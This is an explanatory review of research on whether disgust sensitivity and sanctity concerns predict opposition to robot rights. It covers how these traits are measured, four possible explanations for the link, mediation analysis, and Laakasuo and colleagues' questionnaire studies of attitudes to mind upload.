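# Disgust Sensitivity and Sanctity Concerns as Predictors of Opposition to Robot Rights

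## What disgust sensitivity, sanctity concerns and robot rights mean, and how they are measured

Disgust sensitivity is a personality trait that describes how strongly a person tends to feel disgust, and psychologists estimate it with a questionnaire. Sanctity concerns are the weight a person gives to purity, decency and sacredness when judging right and wrong. Robot rights are legal or moral protections that robots or other AI systems would hold themselves. A law that stopped you smashing your own robot for the robot's sake would count, but a law against smashing a neighbour's robot would not, because it protects the neighbour. The question is whether people who are easily disgusted, or who care a great deal about sanctity, are more likely to reject rights for robots, intimacy between humans and machines, and technologies that blur the line between the two. One such technology is mind upload,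 the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer or other medium.

Even if people with high disgust sensitivity or strong sanctity concerns are also the people who oppose robot rights, the reason would still be unclear. They might object because they see the boundary between human and machine as fixed and think robot rights breach it (a category violation), or because they think machines feel nothing, so there is nobody to protect. The second objection depends on mind attribution, a person's judgment of how far a machine can think or feel. Good evidence that some machine could suffer should weaken that objection but might not affect the first.

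The evidence is mostly indirect because researchers who measured disgust or sanctity have usually asked about mind uploading or sex robots, while those who surveyed people on robot rights have usually measured other traits. Each study's relevance therefore depends a good deal on what its questionnaire contains.

### The Three-Domain Disgust Scale

*Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius, 2009) introduced the disgust questionnaire most relevant here. It argued that disgust evolved to solve three separate problems: avoiding infection, avoiding sexual partners and acts that reduce reproductive success, and avoiding people who break social rules. Respondents rate 21 short descriptions from 0 (not at all disgusting) to 6 (extremely disgusting), with seven items each for pathogen, sexual and moral disgust. Examples are "Stepping on dog poop" for pathogen disgust, "Hearing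 two strangers having sex" for sexual disgust, and "Shoplifting a candy bar from a convenience store" for moral disgust.

To build the scale, the researchers asked 14 students and professors to each list up to 15 things they found disgusting. They cut the 105 suggestions to 58 and gave those to 160 undergraduates. Factor analysis, a technique for finding items whose ratings rise and fall together across people, sorted nearly all of the usable items into three groups that matched the theory. After further rounds, 21 items remained, which the researchers tested on 507 undergraduates. In *The Three Domains of Disgust Scale*, Olatunji, Adams and colleagues later found the same three groups in new samples and reported that scores were reliable over 12 weeks. This stability is the main reason to treat disgust sensitivity as a trait rather than a passing mood.

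The subscales overlap only partly. Tybur and colleagues found correlations of .38 between pathogen and sexual disgust and .17 between pathogen and moral disgust, where 1 means two scores rise together in perfect step, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Many people are therefore disgusted by a bloody cut but not by pornography. Women and men also differ far more on sexual disgust than on the other subscales. Women averaged 4.03 on sexual disgust and men 2.19, compared with 3.94 and 3.76 on pathogen disgust. Any study that links sexual disgust to views on sex robots therefore has to account for gender, because the link may only reflect a difference between women's and men's answers.

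None of the 21 items mentions a machine, which is a strength because a link with attitudes to robots cannot come from overlapping questions. The items on the moral subscale concern lying, stealing, cheating and queue-jumping, so a high score does not indicate strong sanctity concerns, although the subscale's name may suggest otherwise.

Some researchers still use an older instrument, the Disgust Scale–Revised. Tybur and colleagues argue that about half of its 25 items may not measure disgust directly. One item is about avoiding a walk through a graveyard, which is more creepy than disgusting. The distinction matters for robots because unease at a very lifelike machine could easily be a response to creepiness rather than disgust.

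### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Researchers usually measure sanctity concerns with the purity subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on a theory that cultures build their moralities on a few basic concerns. The original version covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, though psychologists dispute whether purity is a separate kind of morality. Researchers often group loyalty, authority and purity as the "binding" foundations because they concern holding a group together, whereas care and fairness protect individuals.

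The original questionnaire has 30 items. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) gives a purity item from each half: "Whether or not someone violated standards of purity and decency" and "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue".

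Two other statements from the original questionnaire cause problems for research on technology. Respondents say whether people should avoid disgusting acts even when no one is harmed, and whether they would call some acts wrong for being unnatural. If researchers find that purity scores predict who calls mind upload unnatural, part of that result is built in, because willingness to condemn things as unnatural already counts towards the purity score.

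*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most psychology samples. The old questionnaire's five-part structure fitted the answers poorly in many countries, and the item on unnatural acts had proved hard to translate for use in Iran. The team split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, meaning reward in line with merit or contribution. They dropped the relevance half, wrote a new pool of 116 items and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. Respondents now rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

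The six new purity items cover chastity, virginity until marriage, the body as a temple, foul language, natural medicines over chemically identical man-made ones, and unease about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish. The revision drops the statements about disgusting and unnatural acts, which removes most of the circularity. In the factor analysis, the chastity and virginity items had loadings (a measure of how closely an item tracks what the group has in common) of .84 and .79, the fetish item .48, and the other three no more than .29. A purity score on the revised questionnaire therefore mainly measures how much someone values sexual restraint, which is much more relevant to opinions about sex with machines than to whether robots should vote.

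Comparing countries also remains a problem after the revision. Purity was the only foundation to exceed Atari and colleagues' limit for items that work differently from one country to another, and they advise caution with national averages.

### Being disgusted, and caring about sanctity

Being easily disgusted, holding sanctity concerns, and feeling disgust at a particular act are three different things, though writers on this subject often conflate them. A person can have one without the others. A nurse who isn't disgusted by blood or vomit may still consider chastity an important virtue. An atheist who cannot bear to look at mouldy food may think purity has nothing to do with ethics. Either of them might feel revolted at seeing a man kiss a robot, or might feel little.

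Atari and colleagues found a correlation of .40 between revised purity scores and disgust sensitivity, measured with the Disgust Scale–Revised. Squaring that correlation shows that the two scores share 16 per cent of their variation, so a researcher who measured only one would know rather little about the other.

A correlation between disgust sensitivity and opposition to a technology therefore does not show that anybody felt disgust at the technology. To show that, a researcher has to ask people how they feel about it or record their reactions as they encounter it. Their answers can be hard to interpret, because people also call corrupt politicians disgusting, and they may not mean it literally. Tybur and colleagues respond to the suspicion that such talk is only rhetoric by citing brain-imaging studies in which thoughts of infection, incest and dishonesty activated some of the same regions.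 This evidence is only suggestive, since one of the regions they list, the amygdala, is also active in fear.

### Measuring opposition to robot rights

The most direct way to measure support for robot rights is to list specific rights and ask people whether they agree with them. Mays, Cummings and Katz developed a questionnaire of this kind in 2024. Its items appear as the *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of instruments for research on human–robot interaction. Nineteen of the 30 items are rights. Respondents say whether robots should be allowed to vote, serve on juries, form trade unions, receive pay for their work, marry or adopt other robots, and decide when they are turned off. The remaining items concern the duties robots would have and the abilities it is acceptable to give them, such as thinking faster than humans.

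These are mostly the civil rights of an adult citizen, and none is simply a right not to be tormented. A respondent who finds the idea of a robot juror ridiculous but wants cruelty to robots outlawed will therefore score as an opponent of robot rights. The catalogue's reviewers gave the scale 85 per cent on their checklist, but judged that its final items do not fully capture the attitude its developers set out to measure.

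A broader approach measures moral consideration, which means treating a being's interests as mattering for its own sake. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, lists several instruments that psychologists developed for people and animals. In one, respondents select from a list the entities for which they feel morally obligated to show concern. Researchers have included robots and whole brain emulations on that list, along with babies, pets and farm animals. In another, respondents place each entity in one of several circles of moral concern. Pauketat also describes substratism, which is giving a being less moral consideration because it is made of silicon or other non-biological material. Substratism could explain a robot's low score on these measures, but the score alone doesn't show it, since a respondent may exclude the robot because it is silicon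 or because they think it has no feelings to consider.

For that reason, many researchers measure mind attribution separately, usually with different scores for thinking and feeling. People readily credit machines with memory and problem-solving but mostly deny that they have emotions. Averaging the two scores would hide how much feeling people attribute to machines, which matters most for moral consideration because suffering requires the capacity to feel.

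Finally, robot rights can mean protection from abuse. Respondents consider a concrete case, such as choosing which robot will receive electric shocks. They only have to prefer that nobody hurt the robot, not grant it legal standing.

A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another without being inconsistent. Most people, for example, would protect dogs from cruelty but would not let them vote. Someone may believe that a machine reasons better than any human but that they owe it nothing, because they think it feels nothing. Another person may object to kicking a robot dog only because of what the habit does to the person kicking. A respondent might also favour letting robots own patents and go to court because it is convenient, as companies can do both although nobody thinks a company has feelings.

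Most of the studies that include a disgust or purity score measured another kind of outcome, condemnation of a human being. Laakasuo and colleagues had participants judge a scientist who uploads his own mind, using statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal". Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues (2020), in *Moral psychology of sex robots*, had participants judge the customer of a brothel with either robot or human workers. Neither outcome measures opposition to robot rights. A participant who supports robot rights could even condemn the brothel customer more harshly, out of concern for the robot.

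### Why purity scores overlap with religion and politics

People can agree that chastity is an important virtue for different reasons and still get the same points on a purity scale. A devout churchgoer may agree because the church teaches it, a conservative with no particular faith because it is traditional, and a third person because casual sex disgusts them. If high scorers oppose some use of robots, the cause could therefore be religious teaching, attachment to tradition or disgust, and the purity score alone cannot show which.

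Atari and colleagues found that revised purity scores correlated at .72 with religiosity and .73 with right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of deference to authority, hostility to outsiders when authorities approve of it, and support for traditional values. The correlation with disgust sensitivity was much lower, at .40. Squaring the correlations shows that purity shares about half its variation with religiosity and about a sixth with disgust sensitivity. Purity also correlated at .50 with social dominance orientation, the preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. This is a further complication because Pauketat lists social dominance among the predictors of giving others less moral consideration. Koverola and colleagues note that in the original questionnaire, purity correlates more strongly with conservatism than the other four foundations do, and is also associated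 with keeping religious rules.

Researchers usually address this by measuring religiosity or politics separately and entering all the scores into a multiple regression, which predicts one outcome from several scores at once. Laakasuo and colleagues, for instance, measured religiosity with a separate questionnaire that asked respondents to rate how important items such as "Praying regularly" were in their lives.

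Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people report their purity score, their religiosity and their opposition to letting robots vote, all on scales from 1 to 7. Purity and opposition correlate at .40. With purity as the only predictor, the regression coefficient (B) is 0.50, so people one point higher on purity are on average half a point higher on opposition. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.66. Roughly, these are the values that fit the data reasonably well; more exactly, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. Zero is well outside the interval, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the link.

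The researchers then control for religiosity, and the coefficient for purity drops to 0.15, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.36. Controlling for religiosity means comparing people who differ in purity but are equally religious. Among them, the data are consistent with a small link or none. The interval also widens because purity and religiosity are closely correlated, so few people score high on one and low on the other, and those few provide most of the information for telling the two apart.

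The drop from 0.50 to 0.15 in this example is consistent with two explanations. Religion may shape both purity scores and opposition, with no other connection between the two. Or religious upbringing may strengthen sanctity concerns, which then produce the opposition. The drop therefore doesn't show that sanctity concerns are unimportant. A regression also can't control for anything the researchers did not measure.

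Atari and colleagues used all six foundations together to predict where people in 19 countries placed themselves on a ten-point left-right scale. The coefficient for purity was only 0.13, against 0.55 for authority. So most of the connection between purity and right-wing politics comes from what purity shares with the other foundations, especially authority. If a study enters purity alone, the coefficient for purity will partly reflect that overlap.

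The size of B depends on the units, so it isn't directly comparable between studies that use different scales. One point on the revised questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale, for example, is a bigger step than one point on a 1-to-7 scale. The sign depends on which way the researchers scored the outcome. Laakasuo and colleagues scored disapproval of mind upload in their pilot study and approval in the next study, so a positive coefficient in the first and a negative one in the second both mean that higher scores on the predictor go with more condemnation.

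## Four explanations of the link, and what each predicts

If people with high disgust sensitivity or strong sanctity concerns oppose robot rights more than other people do, there are at least four possible explanations. They may see robot rights as a category violation, attribute less feeling to machines than other people do, or expect robot rights to hurt somebody. The link could also come from something else, such as religion or age, that affects both the trait and the opinion. Several of these explanations could be true at once, even of the same person.

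### Category violation

*Purity and Danger* (1966), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas, is the classic work on things that fit no category. Douglas took up an older saying that dirt is matter out of place. Soil is fine in a flower bed but dirty on a pillow. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, she argued that avoiding an anomaly strengthens the definition it fails to fit. If so, someone who insists that robots cannot marry may partly be reaffirming what it means to be human.

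Douglas was interested in social order and did not offer a theory of disgust, a word she hardly used. She read many ideas about sexual danger as symbols of how the parts of a society relate to each other. People also don't always reject what they cannot classify. The Lele of central Africa had a cult of the pangolin, a scaly mammal that curls up instead of running away when hunted. According to the British Academy, Douglas suggested that they saw it as sacred partly because it defied classification. A robot that seems half alive might therefore inspire awe as easily as revulsion, and Douglas's argument alone doesn't explain why easily disgusted people would be the ones to object.

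A possible reason comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, who argued that disgust began as a defence against harmful food, came to protect the body's boundary more generally, and eventually extended to the soul. Their original Disgust Scale included items about breaches of the body's surface, such as exposed organs. Some technologies cross that boundary. In the story Laakasuo and colleagues gave their participants, tiny machines enter a scientist's brain and replace his neurons one by one. A robot serving on a jury doesn't enter anyone's body, so Rozin's theory gives a better reason to expect disgust at brain implants, mind upload and sex with machines than at robot rights.

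Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in their review, *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*. They attribute condemnation of brain implants and mind uploading to sexual disgust, but explain some of the ways people treat robots by how people perceive minds.

Robots could still violate a category without touching anyone's body. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) proposed that robots with human-like personalities may belong to a new basic category of being. People seem clear that a robot is not alive in the way a dog is, but they do not treat it quite like a toaster either. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that robots do not fit the categories people find natural because human minds evolved when inanimate objects did not come to life and interact with people. On this view, a person with strong sanctity concerns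 might object to robot rights because such rights officially recognize something between a living being and an object, which that person feels should not exist. The bioethicist Leon Kass has defended repugnance at some new technologies as a form of wisdom.

However, if people come to think of robots as a third kind of thing, robots will fit that new category instead of violating an existing one. A child who grows up talking to machines may see nothing out of place. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with discomfort that fades as people get used to robots, which makes it hard to distinguish from an explanation based on unfamiliarity alone.

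### Mind attribution

Another possibility is that people with strong sanctity concerns think a robot has no feelings to protect. They might believe that feeling requires a soul, and that God gives souls to humans but not to machines. No amount of clever behaviour would then convince them that a robot could suffer. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that people intuitively separate mind from matter, and that intuitions about the soul are closely linked to ritual purity and disgust.

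Beliefs about the soul seem to matter for some sanctity judgments. In *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) report that believing that suicide taints the soul was one of the main predictors of how immoral people thought suicide was. But that finding concerns a human act, and extending it to what machines can feel is conjecture.

The conjecture could even be backwards. Someone who believes that a mind can leave its body may imagine a mind in a machine more easily than someone who thinks feeling requires a living brain. The explanation also fits sanctity concerns better than disgust sensitivity, since a person who cannot stand mouldy food has no obvious reason to doubt that a robot feels pain.

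To test whether mind attribution explains opposition to robot rights, researchers have to ask whether respondents think a robot's feelings are real. People can say that a robot is frightened in the way they say that a cartoon mouse is frightened, without believing that either actually feels fear.

### Perceived harm

A person may also oppose robot rights because they expect those rights to harm people. They might worry that companies will blame their robots for accidents, or that children will grow up confused about what a family is. This explanation differs from mind attribution because the potential victims are human, and the worry makes sense whether or not robots feel anything.

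Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) defend a general theory of this kind, called dyadic morality, in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*. It holds that the more people see an act as intentionally harming a vulnerable victim, the more they condemn it. An apparently separate concern with purity would then be a concern about harm that outsiders don't notice. For instance, Brahmins in India considered it wrong for a son to eat chicken soon after his father's death, partly because they believed it stopped the father's soul from reaching the afterlife.

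Gray and colleagues reviewed how psychologists defined purity in 158 papers from 1990 to 2019. They identified about nine meanings, including avoiding infection, chastity, self-control, keeping to the natural order and respecting God. The average definition combined three or four of them. In 116 papers, the definition and the measure did not cover exactly the same meanings. A researcher might, for example, define purity as spiritual integrity and then ask about germs. About three-quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm, explicitly or implicitly. Gray and colleagues conclude that the examples have little in common except the lack of an obvious victim.

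Participants often see a victim even in acts meant to be impure rather than harmful. When people rated acts that earlier researchers had designed as one or the other, their ratings of harm and impurity correlated at .89, and they rated the harmful acts as more impure than the supposedly impure ones. Many people may therefore use "impure" to mean little more than "immoral".

Strangeness also complicates comparisons of purity and harm, because researchers have often compared a bizarre purity violation, such as eating pizza off a corpse, with a more familiar harm, such as murder. Rottman and Young (2019) found that judgments of purity violations depend much less on how often or how much someone does them than judgments of harm do. For example, starving ten goats seems worse than starving one, but having sex with a goat once seems about as bad as doing it repeatedly. Gray and colleagues reply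 that a single act this rare reveals a lot about a person's character, whether or not it has anything to do with purity. The same objection applies to robot rights, which most people find strange, so someone who scores high on disgust sensitivity or sanctity may simply dislike odd proposals.

Gray and colleagues also doubt that feeling disgusted makes people judge more harshly. They cite a meta-analysis that pooled experiments in which researchers exposed people to things like bad smells before asking for moral judgments. The exposure made judgments only 0.11 standard deviations harsher on average, and the effect disappeared after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. But these experiments tested momentary disgust, while disgust sensitivity is a trait. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* (Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues,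 2019) studied 632 people and found that those more easily disgusted by body odour judged purity violations more harshly. The trait may therefore predict condemnation even if momentary disgust does not cause it.

### How moral foundations researchers reply

Haidt, Graham and Ditto, three of the researchers behind moral foundations theory, answered the harm theory in a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They write that they never claimed purity works in isolation from harm. In their theory, a foundation is an inborn readiness to learn certain moral concerns, which each culture then develops in its own way. Someone can therefore find an act both degrading and harmful without contradicting the theory.

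Haidt, Graham and Ditto also object that dyadic morality stretches "harm" to include damage to groups, institutions and souls. Even if everyone condemns only what they see as harmful, that doesn't explain why conservatives see harm where liberals see none. They concede that judgments about harm are more common than other moral judgments, at least in Western cultures.

Other critics object to reducing morality to a single concern. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) dispute the implication that an act offends people morally only if they think it causes suffering. In *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023) argue that evidence on why people treat self-control as a moral matter is inconsistent with any theory based only on harm or only on fairness.

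The suicide research is strong evidence for their view because suicide is plainly harmful, so harm ought to dominate people's judgments. Across six studies, Rottman and colleagues found that ratings of impurity explained 34.5 per cent of the variation in how wrong people considered suicide, while ratings of harm explained 5.6 per cent. The purity subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire explained 30.3 per cent, and the harm subscale 0.0 per cent. Religion could account for some of this, because purity scores track it closely. Rottman and colleagues also allow that people may sometimes judge an act impure first and perceive harm in it later.

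A respondent who says that robot marriage would damage the family may expect that damage only because the marriage breaches a boundary they consider fixed. In that case, category violation and perceived harm would be two stages of one process, though a questionnaire would record the answer as perceived harm.

### Common causes

Finally, disgust sensitivity and sanctity concerns might have no influence on opposition to robot rights. Religion or conservatism could produce both high purity scores and opposition. So could age, if older people value chastity more and have less experience with robots, which may make robot rights seem absurd to them.

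Disapproval of stem-cell research, another disputed technology, correlates strongly with purity scores, but Gray and colleagues cite later work that attributes the correlation to a common cause, religion. They also point out that who scores high depends on the questions asked. If researchers asked about yoga and juice cleanses instead of chastity, they would probably find that liberals cared more about purity. The link between purity scores and opposition to robot rights might then shrink or reverse.

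Familiarity is harder to measure than religiosity, politics or age. Laakasuo and colleagues wrote a 12-item questionnaire on science fiction, with statements such as "I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction". Exposure to science fiction only roughly indicates experience with real robots, because someone can love films about androids without ever having interacted with a social robot.

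### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis is a common way to estimate how much of a link runs through some third variable, called the mediator. Its basic formula is:

**total effect = direct effect + a × b**

The total effect is the trait's coefficient in a regression that predicts opposition without the mediator. In the mediation model, a is how much the mediator rises with each extra point on the trait, and b is how much opposition rises with each extra point on the mediator among people who score the same on the trait. Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, the part of the total effect that runs through the mediator. The direct effect is the trait's coefficient when the regression includes the mediator.

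In an invented example, a survey measures sanctity concerns, the belief that robots feel nothing, and opposition to robot rights, all from 1 to 7. People one point higher on sanctity concerns are on average 0.50 points higher on the belief that robots feel nothing, so a is 0.50. Among people with equal sanctity concerns, each extra point on that belief is associated with 0.40 points more opposition, so b is 0.40. The indirect effect is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. If the direct effect is 0.10, the total effect is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, and the indirect effect through mind attribution is two-thirds of the total.

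Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, used this method to test whether perceived harm explains why easily disgusted people condemn certain acts. In one study, 169 Americans answered questions about disgust, same-sex marriage and how dangerous the world is. After politics and age were controlled for, each additional standard deviation of disgust sensitivity was associated with 0.32 points more condemnation of same-sex marriage. The coefficients a and b were 0.43 and 0.54, giving an indirect effect of 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). The direct effect was 0.09, and its interval included zero.

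The harm measure in that study has an obvious weakness, because the authors asked participants whether society was close to chaos, not whether same-sex marriage would hurt anyone. They chose this question to measure how much harm people see in general, but note that the answers correlate with right-wing authoritarianism. The indirect effect could therefore partly reflect a common cause that their question on politics did not fully capture.

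Even with perfect measures, a one-off survey cannot show that the trait changes the mediator and the mediator changes the opinion. The formula can be applied in whichever order the researcher assumes. In the invented example, people might oppose robot rights first and then tell themselves that robots feel nothing. If opposition is the mediator, the belief is the outcome, and all three scores have the same spread, the total effect of 0.50 splits into a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of 0.30 × 0.33, or about 0.10. Both versions fit the data equally well. Schein and colleagues swapped disgust and harm and found almost no indirect effect in that order, but this does not test whether condemnation comes before perceived harm.

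An unmeasured cause can also inflate b. If unfamiliarity with robots makes people both doubt that robots feel and oppose robot rights, that doubt will predict opposition even without influencing it.

Another problem is that several mediators can seem to explain the same link. In a second study, Schein and colleagues asked 145 people to react to religious or antireligious statements such as "God does not exist". The total effect of feelings of disgust on condemnation was 0.72, of which 0.52 ran through perceived harm. With anger as the mediator instead, the indirect effect was 0.45. The two indirect effects add up to more than the total effect, which suggests that the ratings of harm and anger overlap heavily. Schein and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are not strict evidence of causation.

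### Five tests

Experiments give better evidence because researchers can change what participants believe about the machine. They might tell a randomly chosen half of participants that a robot feels pain and the other half that it doesn't, then compare support for its rights. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should be similar in religion, age and familiarity with robots.

The important result is how the gap in opposition between high and low scorers on the trait changes. If learning that the robot feels pain makes everyone equally more supportive, mind attribution matters for robot rights but doesn't explain why high scorers are more opposed. It can explain that only if opposition falls further among high scorers. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap if it alone is true.

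| Test | Category violation | Mind attribution | Perceived harm | Common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control for mind attribution | Gap remains | Gap shrinks or disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains, unless the common cause also affects mind attribution |
| Tell participants that the machine feels | Gap remains or widens | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Tell participants that no harm follows | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
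| Make the machine more humanlike | Gap widens | Gap narrows if high scorers become more willing to credit it with feeling | Gap remains, unless the machine looks more dangerous | Gap remains |
| Compare the same act without a machine | Gap is much smaller without the machine | Gap is smaller if everyone agrees that the other being feels | Gap is similar if people see as much harm | Gap is similar if the act is equally untraditional or unfamiliar |

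If the category-violation explanation is right, a machine that feels might widen the gap because it comes closer to the boundary with humans. Greater human likeness could do the same, and researchers have studied reactions to very humanlike machines in the laboratory. However, likeness is an imprecise test because a realistic face can make a robot seem both more out of place and more capable of feeling, and these two effects on the gap could cancel out.

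The first three tests barely separate category violation from common causes, since the gap could remain under both. It helps more to compare reactions to the same act with and without a machine. Koverola and colleagues did this for intimacy by comparing judgments of customers at robot and human brothels. For robot rights, a researcher could ask whether a robot may own a patent and whether a company may. If people with strong sanctity concerns object more than others only to the robot, a general dislike of change is a poor explanation. The researcher would still need to measure religiosity and familiarity with robots, because either could produce an objection specific to machines.

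Telling participants what a robot feels or what harm will follow also works only if they believe it. A person who thinks feeling requires a soul may read that a robot feels pain and reject the premise. Their opposition would then stay the same, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence of a category violation when the real reason was mind attribution. The same can happen when participants are told that nobody will get hurt. Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards how much they think the robot feels and what harm they expect.

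## Questionnaire studies of uploading a mind to a machine

Research on mind upload gives the clearest evidence that sanctity concerns and sexual disgust predict opposition to a technology that mixes human and machine. Between 2018 and 2023, a group led by Michael Laakasuo at the University of Helsinki published results from five samples in which almost 2,000 people in total judged a fictional scientist for moving his mind into a computer. People with higher purity scores condemned him more in all four samples with purity results, and people with higher sexual disgust did so in all three with sexual disgust results, while pathogen disgust hardly predicted condemnation.

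### The scientist and his nano-machines

All the participants read a version of the same story, which appears in full in *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021). In 2050, a neuroscientist called Henry Willington sits in his office chair, puts a needle in his arm and starts a program. Machines the size of a cell enter his blood and travel to his brain. They copy one brain cell at a time to a computer, then take over that cell's function. Once the computer holds a complete simulation of the brain, it disconnects the machines. Henry's body collapses to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer.

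Henry also breaks the rules by going ahead without permits for human experimentation, because they would take a long time and he trusts his technique. A participant could condemn him for recklessness without objecting to mind upload itself. The questions, such as whether the scientist should be punished, do not separate the two objections.

In the pilot for their 2018 paper, Laakasuo and colleagues averaged ten answers of this kind into a disapproval score from 1 to 7. In the next three studies, they used nine answers and scored approval instead, so the coefficients have opposite signs.

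### Four samples, one recurring link

The pilot's 268 participants were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Purity predicted disapproval of mind uploading even among people who were equally religious and keen on science fiction. Religiosity also independently predicted disapproval, with a coefficient of 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19). People who enjoy analytical thinking disapproved less, but that link disappeared once the model included purity.

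For Study 1, the researchers set up a small laboratory in a public library in Espoo, Finland, and recruited 160 visitors. They varied where the scientist's mind ended up. Religiosity predicted condemnation here too, but its coefficient shrank from −0.18 to −0.01 when the researchers added the moral foundations to the model. Scores on a questionnaire about six broad personality traits did not predict condemnation.

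Study 2 took place in the same library with 221 people. The scientist now swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of injecting them, and participants filled in the Three-Domain Disgust Scale. Study 3 repeated the main measures online with 303 people, mostly women in their twenties, recruited through Finnish student associations.

The table gives coefficients from the reduced models, after the researchers dropped most of the predictors that were not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

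| Study | High score means | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (268) | Disapproval | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | No result given | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.03) |
| Study 1 (160) | Approval | −0.27 (−0.49 to −0.05) | Not measured | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.38) |
| Study 2 (221) | Approval | −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.11) | −0.20 (−0.32 to −0.08) | 0.29 (0.16 to 0.42) |
| Study 3 (303) | Approval | −0.14 (−0.28 to −0.00) | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.33) |

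Pathogen disgust had a coefficient of 0.06 in Study 2, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.20. The pilot used a different questionnaire about disease, which covers how easily people think they catch infections and how much they dislike germs. Neither score predicted disapproval. Participants evidently did not react to a swarm of tiny machines in the blood as they would to an infection.

If two people have purity scores of 2 and 6 but the same scores on everything else in the model, the pilot predicts that the person with the higher purity score should disapprove of the scientist more by 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 point on the seven-point scale, with an interval from 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 to 4 × 0.35 = 1.40. That person should approve less by 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 points in Study 2 and by 4 × 0.14 = 0.56 points in Study 3. The predicted gap is at most about one step on the answer scale, even though the two people disagree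 about nearly everything on the purity subscale. All the predictors in the reduced models together explained about a third of the variation in the library studies, a fifth in the pilot and a tenth in Study 3.

### How far to trust the coefficients

Laakasuo and colleagues describe the 2018 studies as purely exploratory. They added predictors in stages, then removed those that were not significant, which tends to make the remaining results look more certain than they are. In Study 1, for instance, the interval for purity ran from −0.49 to 0.01 when all five moral foundations were in the model. It excluded zero only after they dropped the weaker predictors.

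Testing many predictors also makes false positives more likely. The researchers calculate that with 12 variables and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. They attribute several results to chance, including one for care, the moral foundation that concerns suffering. But people with higher care scores condemned the upload more strongly in both library studies, with coefficients of −0.23 and −0.25, almost as large as those for purity. The link did not appear in the pilot or in Study 3, so it may well be a fluke. If it is real, some participants may have been worried about harm, but none of the four studies asked what harm they expected.

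Purity is a more reliable predictor because the link appeared in every sample, in two countries, online and in person. The evidence that this link is independent of religion is weaker, because only the pilot and Study 1 have published models that include religiosity. Participants in Study 2 completed the religiosity questionnaire, but the published models omit it, and Study 3 did not use it.

Part of the apparent effect of sexual disgust could be a gender difference, because women score far higher than men on that subscale and neither Study 2 nor Study 3 controlled for gender when estimating this effect. In Study 2, the researchers dropped gender before adding sexual disgust because gender was no longer significant once they controlled for interest in science fiction. Its coefficient was still −0.29, though, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.05, so a substantial difference between men and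 women remains possible.

Study 3 also contains a probable misprint. It reports the same R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of .09 and the same F statistic of 9.98 for two models, one with care and one with sexual disgust instead. Sexual disgust clearly predicted approval and care barely did, so the model with sexual disgust should explain roughly two percentage points more of the variation. The error does not affect the coefficients, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

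### Did participants read the upload as a suicide?

Henry leaves his own body lifeless on the floor when he uploads his mind, so participants may have judged the act as suicide. Rottman and colleagues found that purity scores strongly predict condemnation of suicide. The link between purity scores and condemnation of mind upload might therefore have nothing to do with machines.

In Study 2, the researchers told some participants that the scientist's heart kept beating and others that it stopped, which made no difference to approval. They also measured attitudes to suicide, with statements such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". With those attitudes and all five moral foundations in the model, the purity coefficient was −0.32 (−0.52 to −0.12), so attitudes to suicide do not seem to explain the link between purity and approval.

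The 2018 paper also reports that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of mind upload, which would suggest that they saw it as a way to stay alive. This conclusion is doubtful because the paper says that high scores on its suicide scale mean acceptance of suicide. Unless the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis, the positive coefficient of 0.15 means that people who accepted suicide were more accepting of mind upload.

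### The destination made no difference

In Study 1, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. Average approval did not differ significantly between the groups. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people condemn the transfer itself, wherever the mind goes.

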